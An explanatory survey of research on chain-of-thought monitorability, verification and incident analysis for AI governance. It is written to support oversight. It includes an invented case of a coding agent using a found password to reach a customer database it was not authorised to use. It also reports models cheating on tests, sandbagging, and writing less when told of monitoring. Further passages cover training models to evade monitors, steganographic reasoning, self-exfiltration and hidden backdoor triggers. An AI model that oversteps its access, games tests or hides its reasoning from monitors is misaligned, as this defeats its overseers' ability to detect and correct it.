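# Monitorability, Verification and Incident Analysis in Technical AI Governance

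## What are monitorability, verification and incident analysis, and why study them together?

Monitorability, verification and incident analysis are areas of research on how people can find out what artificial intelligence (AI) systems do, and whether the organisations behind them follow the rules. Monitorability is how reliably an observer can detect a given kind of behaviour in an AI system from the reasoning, actions or internal signals the observer can see. Verification means checking claims about a system or its development with evidence that does not depend on trusting whoever makes them. Incident analysis means working out, after something has gone wrong, what happened, why, and what the failure implies for similar systems.

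All of this work serves technical AI governance, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) defines as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". The paper uses "governance" to mean the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. A law that limits what an AI system may do has little force if no one can detect a breach, and the organisation best placed to detect a breach is often the one that would be fined for it.

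### Models, systems, agents and their records

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs. Developers usually have it learn from data instead of writing its rules by hand. An AI system is a model together with the parts that make it usable, such as a user interface or a filter that blocks certain answers. An AI agent can plan, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its surroundings, for example by creating files or using websites, with little or no human oversight. These definitions follow the glossary of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international conference.

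Rules can apply to either of two stages in a model's life, training and inference. During training, a developer runs large amounts of data through the model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, until the outputs improve. During inference, chips use the parameters set in training to compute a reply to each user request. Reuel and colleagues cite a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, that required developers to report training runs of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A ban on using AI for some purpose applies to inference instead.

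A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers or acts. The chain of thought is worth reading because current models do much of their harder reasoning in it, although it does not always match the computation behind the answer.

A log is the stored record of what a system did. For an agent, a full log would include every model call, reasoning step, tool use and exchange with other agents. In *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue that keeping all of this becomes impractical for a large business. They propose a shared format that would record at least which model ran, which tools it used and which data it accessed. They also point out that the records are usually split among several parties that do not share them.

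### An invented case

Suppose a software company asks a coding agent to fix a bug in its billing program and instructs it to use only the billing code and a test server. While searching the code, the agent finds a password that an engineer left in a file, uses it to log in to the customer database, and copies forty records to test its fix. The fix works, but nobody authorised the agent to log in to the database.

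A monitor is a person or program, often another AI model, that reads an agent's reasoning or actions and flags problems. If an agent writes that it has no access to a database but could use a password in a file, a monitor can raise an alarm before it logs in. If the agent doesn't write this, the monitor can still check the login command, but that command may look much like a legitimate one, and it comes at the last moment when anyone could intervene.

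Now the company's largest customer hears of the login. The company replies that the agent copied only forty records, that the monitor was running throughout, and that the model was the version an outside auditor had tested in the spring. Each statement may be true, but the customer has only the company's word for it. Verification would provide evidence. For the claim about the model's version, Reuel and colleagues describe a possible method. The developer loads the model and its filters into secure hardware, where the auditor studies them, and the hardware issues a certificate identifying exactly what the auditor examined. Later, each reply to a user comes with its own certificate, which won't match the auditor's if the model or its filters have changed. Reuel and colleagues note that deployed systems may change more often than auditors can repeat their work, and that the extra computation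 would confine the method to a few critical systems.

Investigators would start with a timeline. They would check whether the company's instructions reached the agent intact, whether the chain of thought mentions the limit on access, and whether the monitor raised an alert that a reviewer dismissed. Different findings would call for different fixes. For example, clearer instructions will not help much if the agent's reasoning shows that it had registered the limit and went ahead anyway. If the database had refused the password, the company would have had a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. It could then have learned most of the same lessons without exposing anyone's records.

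The investigators depend on monitoring for nearly all their evidence. If the company kept only the agent's final answers, no one can reconstruct the rest of what it did. Even a detailed log leaves the customer with a version of the earlier problem, because every entry may be accurate while entries about a second batch of records are missing. An outsider who wants to rely on the investigation needs proof that the log is complete, which is a task for verification. The log also contains customers' data, so the people who most need to read it may have no right to.

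Verification in turn depends on monitoring. Proof that a monitor was running is of little use if the monitor misses most logins of this kind. Outsiders can test for this only if they can see the monitor's input, so *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) treats access to the chain of thought as a precondition for checking developers' own monitoring scores. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern models at inference, counts a chain of thought as monitorable when an outside verifier can use it to confirm that the reasoning follows a permitted pattern, detect deception, and trace how the prompt led to the output. Access varies by developer. According to the same taxonomy, Anthropic can return raw reasoning, a summary or neither, OpenAI provides only summaries, and Google displays the full text in its console but not through its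 API. A customer in the invented case might therefore never see the sentence about the password.

Incidents also inform both kinds of work, because they reveal behaviour that no one had thought to monitor or ask about. This is easiest to see in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Before deploying the agent, the company might have argued that the agent could do no serious harm because it held no password for sensitive systems, a monitor would catch most attempts to reach them, and a person would review each alert. The claim about the monitor depends on measurements of monitorability. The customer can accept that claim only if someone verifies that the monitor in those tests is the one in use. The login disproves the premise about passwords, so the company has to rebuild the argument even if nobody misused any records.

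### Where the research agenda comes from

Reuel and colleagues produced the most detailed map of the wider field. They sorted its open problems by six capacities that people need in order to govern AI, and by whether those capacities apply to data, computing hardware, models and algorithms, or deployment. They also listed about a hundred example research questions.

| Capacity | Meaning | In the invented case |
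|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Evaluating a system's abilities, risks and wider effects | Testing beforehand whether the agent tends to use passwords that it finds |
| Access | Letting outsiders examine systems and data at an acceptable cost to privacy | Giving investigators the log without exposing customers |
| Verification | Checking claims about a system's development, behaviour, abilities and safety | Confirming that the audited model was the one at work |
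| Security | Protecting the parts of a system from theft, misuse and tampering | Preventing anyone from editing the log |
| Operationalisation | Turning legal and ethical aims into technical procedures and standards | Defining "authorised use" in terms of an agent's permissions |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Following how AI develops and spreads, and with what effects | Finding out how often such logins happen elsewhere |

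Assessment means finding something out, such as what data a developer used to train a model, while verification means checking whether a claim is true, such as the claim that a developer trained a model on a particular dataset. Incident reporting comes under ecosystem monitoring. According to the paper, existing public incident databases draw on news articles, so they probably cover only some incidents and contain little about the models or safeguards involved. Monitorability has no row of its own and draws on several others.

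The paper does not claim that solving every problem on its list would solve AI governance, and it warns that some of the tools could do harm. For instance, hardware that reveals secret training runs could also be used to spy on individuals who use the same chips for legitimate purposes.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives monitoring a more prominent place. A committee that included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Lan Xue drafted it, and more than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed it in April 2025. It divides technical safety research into risk assessment, development and control, where control means watching a system after its creation and intervening when necessary. Much of the part on control is about monitoring. For single systems, this covers inputs, outputs, chains of thought, internal workings, hardware and users. For the "ecosystem"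 of many systems, it includes tracing how people use AI, authenticating agents online and building the infrastructure for logs. The document also links monitoring to incident analysis, because monitoring helps people write incident reports. Rival companies or countries might share these reports for the same reason that competing aircraft manufacturers share accident data.

In the Singapore document, "verification" means showing that a system meets its specification. A developer could do that thoroughly in private, and outsiders would still have to take its word for the result. Laws and treaties call for a different kind of verification, which is checking other people's claims.

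### Three meanings of "monitorability"

In the invented case, monitorability concerns detecting misbehaviour from an agent's reasoning or actions. Davies and Bearman use the word this way. The indicators they want developers to publish include the share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses, and how much better a monitor performs with the chain of thought than with the actions alone. Monitorability in this sense is a matter of degree and can vary between kinds of behaviour.

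Other writers focus on tracking deployed systems across an economy. A monitor might catch nearly every bad login in a laboratory while most companies run no monitor at all. Srikumar and Nguyen judge in an opinion article that no mature infrastructure yet exists for monitoring agents at scale. They report that among the tools agents use, the share that act directly, by editing files, running code or making payments, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The computing that monitoring requires is one obstacle, though it has shrunk in at least one case. Anthropic cut the computing overhead of one of its real-time filters from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and keeping the heavier analysis for the small part that looked risky. The human work may be harder to reduce, because someone has to judge each alert. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a figure of 71% of staff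 in cybersecurity operations centres suffering from burnout. They advise companies to monitor an agent that checks loan applications far more closely than one that summarises meetings.

Yampolskiy (2024), in *On monitorability of AI*, sets the much more demanding standard of foreseeing a system's advanced capabilities, and the harm they might do, before they appear. His formal definition uses a system A, its possible inputs I and outputs O, a set of safety criteria C, and a set U of potential advanced capabilities within O. Monitorability is the ability to predict the right subset of U for each input, which he writes as the mapping M(A): I → P(U), where P(U) is the set of all subsets of U. With ten potential capabilities, there are 1,024 possible subsets for each input. Monitorability is high only if the predictions are accurate for all inputs.

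Yampolskiy argues that advanced systems cannot meet this standard. Some abilities appear only in response to particular inputs, and no developer can try every input. He considers the objection that seemingly sudden abilities have forerunners in smaller models, but replies that this helps only with abilities someone thought to test for. He also cites a mathematical result by Goldwasser and colleagues showing that a malicious developer can plant a hidden trigger in a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) that inspectors cannot feasibly find, even with the complete code. A system might also behave well only when observed, much as Volkswagen programmed its engines to cut emissions during tests. And some processes may be so complex that the only way to learn their outcome is to run them.

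The point about untested abilities is strong. Yampolskiy's main conclusion is that no one can guarantee a complete forecast of what an advanced system will be able to do. This conclusion does not depend on his comparison with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which is only an analogy and adds little.

That conclusion leaves largely open whether misbehaviour can be detected. Everyone at the software company knew that the agent could log in to a database. The monitor had to recognise when the agent used that ability where it shouldn't, which does not require predicting new abilities. The same difference appears in Yampolskiy's formula, which lists safety criteria but does not use them to map inputs to capabilities. His test also requires accuracy for all inputs. A monitor that catches nine in ten unauthorised logins would fail that test but still be well worth having alongside tighter password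 controls.

Some of Yampolskiy's reasons do apply to monitoring, since an agent that behaves differently under observation, or acts faster than a reviewer can respond, is a problem for any monitor. Researchers can measure the size of these problems in experiments, but they cannot deduce it from an argument that forecasting is impossible. Yampolskiy also lists partial remedies, including a comprehensive log of a system's thoughts and actions. He supports this one by quoting the researcher Alexey Turchin, who argued that an AI cannot hide its thoughts before it has decided to hide them, so an observer could in principle catch that decision. This assumes that the AI makes the decision in a form people can read. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all disclosed signs that their most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor in this way.

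## Why can a model's reasoning be monitored, and what could end that?

People can monitor a model's reasoning because current models write much of it down in ordinary language before they act. Developers adopted this written reasoning, called the chain of thought, to make models better at tasks such as mathematics and coding, and its value for safety was a side effect. That value could therefore be lost if a more efficient method achieved the same performance without written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains why the chain of thought is informative and why it may not remain so. Its contributors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body.

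### Why long reasoning passes through the text

Nearly all leading AI systems use an architecture called the Transformer. A Transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes each token through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer works on the results of the layer below it, both for the current token and for earlier ones. Information therefore travels up the stack and forward along the text. It can return to the bottom only through the tokens the model writes. The top layer's result determines the next token, which then enters the stack at the bottom.

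The number of layers in a model limits how many steps it can take without writing when each step needs the result of the one before. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each layer completes one step, and a task takes 1,000 such steps. A long prompt does not help, because information from every token still passes through the same 100 layers. To get past 100 steps, the model has to write a token that carries its intermediate result forward. It would have to write at least nine tokens before it could give the answer, and in practice far more, since a single token holds little information.

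Korbak and colleagues compare the chain of thought to working memory, a store of partial results that later reasoning can use. They also cite a theoretical result that a Transformer with a chain of thought is strictly more powerful than one without.

None of this ensures that a person can read what the model writes, since a model could in principle give words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly don't, because in pretraining, the first stage of training, they learn how people use words from vast amounts of text. They combine both points in what they call the externalised reasoning property: for sufficiently difficult tasks, a Transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and by default humans can understand that chain of thought. The first part follows from how Transformers work, but the second is an observation about today's models, and further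 training could make it false.

The chain of thought is also often candid, partly because of how developers train reasoning models. They use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader scores only the final answer, there is no direct pressure to make the reasoning look acceptable, so it may include plans that would lower the model's score if they appeared in the answer. Before exploiting flaws in a test or manipulating data, models have written phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage". Developers also read the reasoning to find bugs in their tests and to notice when a model has recognised that it is being tested.

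### Necessity and propensity

A model may write out its reasoning because it cannot complete the task otherwise (necessity) or because it tends to do so even when it could manage without (propensity). Necessity gives much better assurance that the reasoning can be monitored, because a change in training or instructions can alter a tendency but the model cannot drop text it needs.

The coding agent in the invented case could misuse the password without long reasoning, because it needed only one command to log in and another to copy the records. If it wrote about the password first, it did so from propensity rather than necessity, and the company was lucky to get a warning. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) describes AISI tests in which all five models cheated, and some wrote hardly any reasoning about the step where they did so.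 OpenAI has found that its GPT-6 Astra model sometimes writes less when told about monitoring, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*.

Korbak and colleagues admit that no one knows how much of the success of monitoring so far comes from necessity and how much from propensity. They also note that even when a model needs to reason in text, the externalised reasoning property implies only that some of its reasoning will appear there. A model might write out the harmless part of a plan and work out the incriminating part in its activations, the numbers that its layers pass to one another.

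Some of the worst harms may not require difficult reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many do, especially sabotage and other acts that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection. But people are giving agents more authority, and an agent that controls a company's bank account could empty it with one short command. As models become able to do more reasoning in their activations, fewer tasks will require them to write anything out. The necessity argument is therefore likely to cover fewer tasks over time, and developers need to keep measuring which ones it still covers.

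### A safety case without full faithfulness

A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the answer. Experiments have repeatedly found unfaithful ones. Some left out considerations that the answer depended on, and others merely justified an answer after the fact. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, argues that a safety case based on this text can still tolerate a good deal of unfaithfulness.

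Schulz uses four categories of safety case. An inability case is an argument that the system cannot cause a catastrophe in any plausible setting, and a control case is an argument that safeguards would stop it from causing one. A trustworthiness case rests on evidence that the system reliably would not cause a catastrophe even though it could. A deference case relies on the judgement of another AI system that people already trust. Developers have mostly relied on inability, which is the easiest to show, but that option is disappearing as models become more capable. Schulz notes that Anthropic raised the safety level of Claude Opus 4 because of the model's improved abilities in areas related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

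Monitoring the chain of thought would let a developer keep part of the inability argument. For example, the developer would show that a model cannot copy its own parameters to a server outside the developer's control (self-exfiltration) without a chain of thought, and that when it has one, a monitor would flag any reasoning about exfiltration in time to stop it. If both claims hold, the argument works even if the chain of thought contains irrelevant or misleading passages, or the model does plenty of unwritten computation on harmless tasks.

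Schulz bases the claim about the monitor on experiments by Emmons and colleagues, who found that models reported their steps faithfully when they needed the text to reach the result. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, have since found cases where monitoring fails even though the model needed its chain of thought to reach the answer. A developer would therefore have to test the monitor on the dangerous reasoning itself rather than infer its reliability from the difficulty of the task.

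Testing what a model can do without its chain of thought is hard. A developer can run the usual tests of dangerous capabilities and block the section in which the model normally reasons, but the model may then reason in its reply to the user, and the test would overstate what it can do without written reasoning. Understating this ability is more dangerous and can happen in at least two ways. Some models perform better when they can produce meaningless filler tokens, because each extra token gives them room for more parallel computation, so a test that allows no extra tokens may underestimate their ability. A model might also deliberately underperform, which is called sandbagging.

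Schulz recommends testing the monitor with the method of Emmons and colleagues, who gave models increasing help in hiding their reasoning. They first explained the monitoring to the model, then gave it strategies for evading the monitor and private space for planning, then searched automatically for better strategies. Finally, they used RL to train the model against the monitor, and with enough of this training the model escaped detection completely.

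Before concluding that a model cannot evade the monitor, a developer must decide how much of this help to give the model, which depends on what the monitor is for. If the monitor will guard a widely used system, Schulz would include any help that someone could put in a prompt. A deployed model is likely to come across descriptions of these tricks, including in research papers on monitoring. If the monitor is only for testing before release, the developer has more freedom, and could remove such descriptions from the training data or give the monitor the same information as the model.

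RL is harder to deal with because enough of it defeats the monitor. The developer therefore has to estimate how much training pressure leads a model to evade it, and whether ordinary training applied comparable pressure. Schulz calls a rigorous comparison an open problem, and a model that sandbags could invalidate the whole series of tests. Given these serious gaps, the roadmap is better read as a list of what a developer would need to establish than as a safety case anyone could make today.

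Even after finishing an argument about self-exfiltration, the developer would need a separate argument for every other route to catastrophe, including routes that involve no readable reasoning. The login in the invented case needed no written reasoning, so the company would have to base that argument on its password controls.

### How monitorability could be lost

Korbak and colleagues trace several of the threats to training. RL that rewards only outcomes keeps the reasoning candid but gives the model no incentive to keep it readable. It reinforces whatever text precedes a correct answer, including private abbreviations and odd uses of words. As developers use more computing power for this stage, the model can lose the habits it learned from human writing. Earlier research had found that language models drift away from legible English under outcome-based rewards.

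Schulz calls the result encoded reasoning and distinguishes linguistic drift, steganography and alien reasoning. Drifted text looks strange, so a reader at least knows that something is wrong. Steganography hides a message inside text that looks normal, so a monitor might miss it. Alien reasoning might be in plain view but follow a logic that people cannot understand.

A developer can also train on the reasoning directly, which researchers call process supervision. The grader might reward shorter reasoning, valid steps or a particular style, or penalise offensive content. Suppose a developer retrains the invented coding agent and deducts points whenever its reasoning mentions using a password without permission. The agent can avoid the penalty by not using such passwords, or by using them and not mentioning it. If the grader scores only the reasoning, both earn the same score, so training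 may produce either. A monitor that reads the chain of thought would flag fewer violations in both cases.

Training can affect a model's reasoning even when only its answers are graded. The same parameters usually produce both the reasoning and the final answer, so training that makes answers look harmless may make the reasoning look harmless too. Also, if human raters see the chain of thought while they judge answers, their reactions to it can shape a reward model, a program that learns to imitate human preferences. Developers may then use the reward model to score answers alone, without realising that it also reflects the raters' reactions to the reasoning.

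A third indirect route is a kind of natural selection. Developers use monitors to find training tasks in which a model can score by cheating, and then fix those tasks. This is sensible, but over many training runs it removes the forms of cheating that a monitor can detect and leaves the rest, even if nobody trains the model against the monitor.

The architecture itself could change. Researchers have built models in which information can return to the lower layers without becoming a token. Some feed the network's internal state back in as the next input, and others run some of the layers several times before writing each token. Either approach lets a model take many more dependent steps without writing them out, so the argument from necessity no longer holds. Schulz, who calls such unwritten reasoning neuralese, hopes that another program could translate it into language. The developer would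 then have to show that the translation was accurate, which is much like the faithfulness problem that the argument from necessity was meant to avoid.

Agents could also become harder to monitor if the way they store memories changes. Current agents store their notes and exchange messages as text. In a summary of AISI's work on oversight, Taylor warns that future systems might store memories as vectors, which are lists of numbers, or keep updating their parameters between sessions. A monitor might then see a short, ordinary-looking command when the reason for it was something the system had stored a week earlier. If the parameters had changed since an incident, investigators might also be unable to reproduce what happened by running the current model again.

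Some of these losses would be easier to notice than others. Adopting a new architecture is a deliberate decision, so a developer can weigh the loss of monitorability and tell others about it. Drift under RL and indirect pressure happen gradually during ordinary work, so a developer that doesn't measure monitorability might learn of the change only after a monitor has missed something important.

### What the "Loss of Oversight" report found

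*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at UK AISI (May 2026), is the widest survey of these threats. It draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-governmental organisations and universities, as well as a literature review and the team's own analysis. It covers audits before deployment, monitoring during use and investigation after incidents. UK AISI's introduction to the report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, lists four "oversight surfaces" that people can examine: a model's activations, its chain of thought, its actions in the outside world and its communication with other AI systems.

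The report identifies more than twenty pathways by which oversight could degrade and rates them for likelihood and severity. Likelihood is the chance that a problem will reach the stated severity before AI systems fully automate AI research and development. It is expressed using the PHIA probability yardstick, which British intelligence analysts use to give words fixed numerical ranges, so "likely" means a 55–75% chance. Severity measures how badly the problem would damage the kind of oversight in question, on a scale from low to extremely high. The top grade means that the problem would substantially compromise that kind of oversight and leave no clear fallback.

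The report expresses less confidence in any single pathway than in the overall direction. This is reasonable because if two independent pathways each had a 55% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one would be about 80%. The pathways in the report are not independent, since several stem from more RL or more capable models. That lowers the chance that at least one will occur but raises the chance that several will occur together, which is worse for anyone who relies on one kind of monitoring to back up another.

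The ratings are still judgements, and they are hard to check. They refer to a milestone whose date is disputed, and they explicitly exclude AI systems far more capable than people. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) has since reported, from AISI's tests of new models, that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than the team had anticipated.

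The report does not claim that oversight has already failed. Taylor, its first author, says in a personal comment that people can usually catch a current model deliberately doing something bad, either by reading its chain of thought or because the model admits it. Catching a flaw the model cannot report, such as a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, is much harder.

The experts disagreed about whether models that reason in hidden states will replace those that reason in text. Such a change would remove one of the best sources of evidence. They also disagreed about alignment honeypots, which are staged situations that give a model an opportunity to misbehave. Developers use the results to argue that a model is safe to release. But frontier models are increasingly able to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, so good behaviour in a honeypot may reveal little about what the model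 would do elsewhere.

### Could other signals take its place?

If the chain of thought became uninformative, people could still watch what a system does. Taylor describes monitoring actions alone as a floor for oversight. It works when a harmful action is obviously incriminating, such as deleting a company's backups, but less well for actions like the invented agent's login, which people could clearly identify as unauthorised only by reading the agent's reasoning.

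Developers can combine action monitoring with control measures, which block a suspicious action, reverse it, or have the model try again. These measures make imperfect monitors more useful. Korbak and colleagues note that a monitor with many false alarms may be acceptable if the model can easily try again. The experts in AISI's interviews disagreed about whether control measures would be sufficient to prevent harm. If they were, developers would need less proof that the model itself was well behaved. Control measures seem most likely to be sufficient for software work, where a developer can often undo a change, and much less likely for payments, publishing information, or other actions that no one can reverse.

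White-box methods examine a model's activations, which is useful because the model has to compute its plan somewhere, even if it writes nothing. The simplest method is a linear probe, a small classifier trained to detect the pattern of activations that accompanies a behaviour such as deception. Some developers have begun to use probes in products, while researchers still use the more advanced methods mainly in experimental audits. According to Financial Express, OpenAI is looking into activation monitoring as an alternative to relying on Astra's visible reasoning alone.

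Probes nonetheless depend on the model representing ideas in ways that people can identify. The experts disagreed about how far models will develop concepts that humans don't have, and how much this would matter. Taylor wants researchers to measure whether a model's concepts change during RL and whether this makes probes harder to train. If so, the same training that makes a chain of thought unreadable could also stop probes from working. The case for using white-box methods, such as probes, as a backup for an unreadable chain of thought is therefore weaker than the case for using them alongside a readable one.

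Developers could also train models to be honest about their own behaviour, for instance by having them confess after a task to anything they did wrong. Many of AISI's experts thought that, with enough effort, such training could become a central part of oversight as the need for written reasoning declines. Others doubted that honesty learned in training would carry over to real use. A model might learn to confess only in situations that resemble training, which would be hard to detect because tests are likely to resemble training too.

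### How to preserve monitorability

The most direct precaution is to hide the reasoning from the grader. The developer's software passes only the final output to the automated grader, so the model gains nothing directly from reasoning that looks good. This does not stop the indirect effects of shared parameters or selection, and it works only if the software removes the chain of thought in every training task. An outsider who examined only the finished model would struggle to tell whether the software had done so.

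Publishing the reasoning creates a similar problem. Users could report worrying passages, but embarrassing or legally risky ones would give the developer a reason to train the model to write more cautiously. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation for or against publication. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, declines to recommend it in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), so that developers can put faithful reasoning ahead of reasoning that is fit for the public. Companies also have other motives for keeping the text private, and outsiders still need it to check monitoring scores, as Davies and Bearman point out. Confidential access for auditors would meet much of that need without exposing the developer to the same public pressure.

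AISI's report generalises this precaution, recommending that developers hold out at least one source of evidence from training. For example, a developer might train a model against a monitor of its actions but never against the monitor that reads its chain of thought. If the bad actions stopped but the reasoning still contained plans for them, the developer would know that training had changed only what the model did under observation. The held-out source adds little if it is likely to fail for the same reason as the other. The report also recommends that developers keep reasoning and memory in text where possible, and keep logs detailed enough for investigators to reproduce worrying behaviour.

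Korbak and colleagues want developers to publish monitorability results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model, and to act on those results. If monitorability falls during training, the developer could go back to an earlier saved version of the model. A developer that adopts an architecture whose reasoning people cannot read should explain that decision.

Such measures cost money, and a developer that takes them may lose ground to one that does not. Delaney, Guest and Araujo treat this as a coordination problem in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Everyone might be better off if all developers kept their models' reasoning readable, but each may abandon it for fear of being outcompeted. They use the term "monitorability tax" for the overall cost to a developer of preserving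 monitorability, compared with the benefit to society.

Delaney and colleagues consider voluntary agreements between companies, domestic policy and international agreements, and argue that the choice depends on how much extra it costs to keep reasoning readable. If it costs almost nothing extra, a public promise may be enough. If a hidden-state model could do the same work at half the price, a company would have a strong reason to break its promise, and a law would be more dependable. A national law would put domestic companies at a disadvantage against foreign ones, which is the argument for an international agreement. Each option also needs a way to verify that developers comply, and they sketch measures for this.

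The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, "all else equal", until other methods offer similar insight. It also advises them to count the damage to monitoring as a "significant con" of hidden-state designs. Because the preference applies only when all else is equal, it is useful when the decision is close but offers little protection if developers would have to give up a lot to keep the chain of thought.

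No one yet knows how large the monitorability tax will be, so Delaney and colleagues recommend steps that would make sense whatever its size. Developers should improve their monitorability tests and publish the results, and governments should start developing ways to verify compliance before they need them. Independent researchers should work on ways to monitor and control the next generation of architectures, in case efforts to keep the current ones fail.

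Korbak and colleagues object to any firm commitment of this kind. Process supervision might teach models to reason more safely, and it could help people supervise tasks whose results are hard to evaluate. If it greatly improved a model's alignment, meaning how well its goals match what people intend, a small loss of monitorability might be acceptable. Korbak and colleagues find this plausible, though far from clear, and warn that a policy of preserving the chain of thought no matter what could rule out a better form of safety.

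A developer that trained on a model's chain of thought would struggle to tell whether alignment had improved, because the training makes its usual evidence, the chain of thought itself, less trustworthy. It would have to rely on probes, honesty training or behavioural tests, which AISI's report describes as immature or disputed. At present, the developer would be risking its most informative signal for a benefit it could not measure well. That is a good reason not to train on the reasoning of the most capable models now, but it does not justify a permanent ban, since better probes could change the balance. A rule requiring developers to disclose such training and show what independent evidence they had kept would leave room for that change.

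## How is monitorability measured, and what do the measurements show?

Researchers measure monitorability either by grading the text of a chain of thought or by testing how often a monitor reaches the right conclusion about what a model did. Grading takes few resources and shows whether a person could follow the text. Testing a monitor is closer to what people need in practice, but researchers must already know whether the model misbehaved in each test case, so they usually stage the cases.

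### Grading the text

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) prompt a language model, which they call an autorater, to score each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether the person who asked the question could follow the reasoning. Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the same output.

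Their prompt includes the example of a model finding the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4. A chain of thought that names Pythagoras's theorem and works through the arithmetic gets 4 for both legibility and coverage. One that only takes the square root of 25 gets 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage, because it skips the steps that lead to 25. A complete derivation in German, in reply to an English question, gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

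The autorater grades only tasks that the model solved and that were difficult enough for it to need its chain of thought. Wrong answers often come with confused reasoning, so including them would mix up the model's ability with the readability of its reasoning. The autorater doesn't penalize a model for exploring wrong paths, as long as the chain of thought includes the reasoning that leads to the answer.

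To check the autorater, Emmons and colleagues damaged a good solution to a chemistry problem by hand, replacing explanations with nonsense or deleting steps. They revised the autorater's prompt until its scores matched their own. They then damaged a larger set of good chains of thought automatically. Encoding the text or rewriting it in a fictional language reduced legibility to between 0 and 50% of the maximum. Deleting important steps lowered coverage but often left legibility high.

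The five models tested, all from 2025, scored between 97.3% and 99.9% for legibility and between 95.3% and 99.4% for coverage. Changing the autorater from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash made little difference for most models, though the legibility of Qwen3 235B, the lowest scorer, fell from 97.3% to 93.6%. The autorater also found that Qwen3 sometimes appeared to guess at a crucial step without marking it as a guess, and that Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes argued for one solution and then gave another.

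Scores this close to the maximum are of little use for ranking models, but they make a good baseline because a later fall would be easy to notice. They don't show that the text is faithful, since a model could write out a textbook proof, reach the answer some other way and still get full marks. The scores also depend on the autorater's ability, since a more capable one may fill a gap in the reasoning without noticing that a person could not. Emmons and colleagues advise developers not to train models on these scores, and present the scores as a complement to tests in which a model tries to evade a monitor.

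### Testing a monitor

A monitor can make two kinds of error, missing bad behaviour and flagging good behaviour, so a useful score has to reflect both. Suppose researchers collect 100 runs in which a model misbehaved and 100 clean ones, and a monitor flags 80 of the bad runs and 10 of the clean ones. The true-positive rate, the share of bad runs flagged, is 0.8. The true-negative rate, the share of clean runs not flagged, is 0.9. Multiplying the two rates gives a score of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

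Researchers call this product g-mean² because it is the square of the geometric mean of the two rates. A monitor that flags every run catches all the bad ones but scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags nothing also scores 0. A monitor that flags half of all runs at random scores 0.25, so a score near 0.25 may mean that the monitor got no useful information from its input.

Several developers and researchers use g-mean² with a set of tests that Guan and colleagues published in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes three kinds of test in this set:

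- In an intervention test, researchers change something in the model's surroundings, for example by adding a hint to a question. The monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the answer.
- A process test uses problems with few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires particular theorems. The monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- In an outcome-property test, researchers can measure some property of the output independently, such as whether a coding agent cheated. The monitor has to predict that property.

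Intervention tests need care because a hint doesn't always change the model's answer. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company handled this when testing its model Beam. For each question, it collected 30 responses with the hint and 30 without. It used 18 from each group to decide whether the hint had a reliable effect, and calculated the score from the other 12. If the model gave the hinted answer in 5 of 18 responses without the hint and 12 of 18 with it, the question would stay in the test. A rise from 5 to 9 would be too small to rule out chance. Using the same responses for both steps would favour questions where the hint looked stronger than it was, and the monitor would then seem to miss an influence that was partly due to chance.

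### What an alarm is worth

Misbehaviour is far more common in test sets than in ordinary use. Suppose a company makes a million runs and only one in 10,000 is bad. The monitor that scored 0.72 would catch 80 of the 100 bad runs and miss the other 20, while raising 99,990 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 1,250 would be real. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing them all would take more than 8,300 hours, or over four years for one full-time employee. With so few real alarms, reviewers would also be likely to start dismissing them.

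Responding to alarms automatically avoids having to review them but interrupts a tenth of the company's legitimate work, which is a problem if each alarm locks a customer's account or wakes an engineer.

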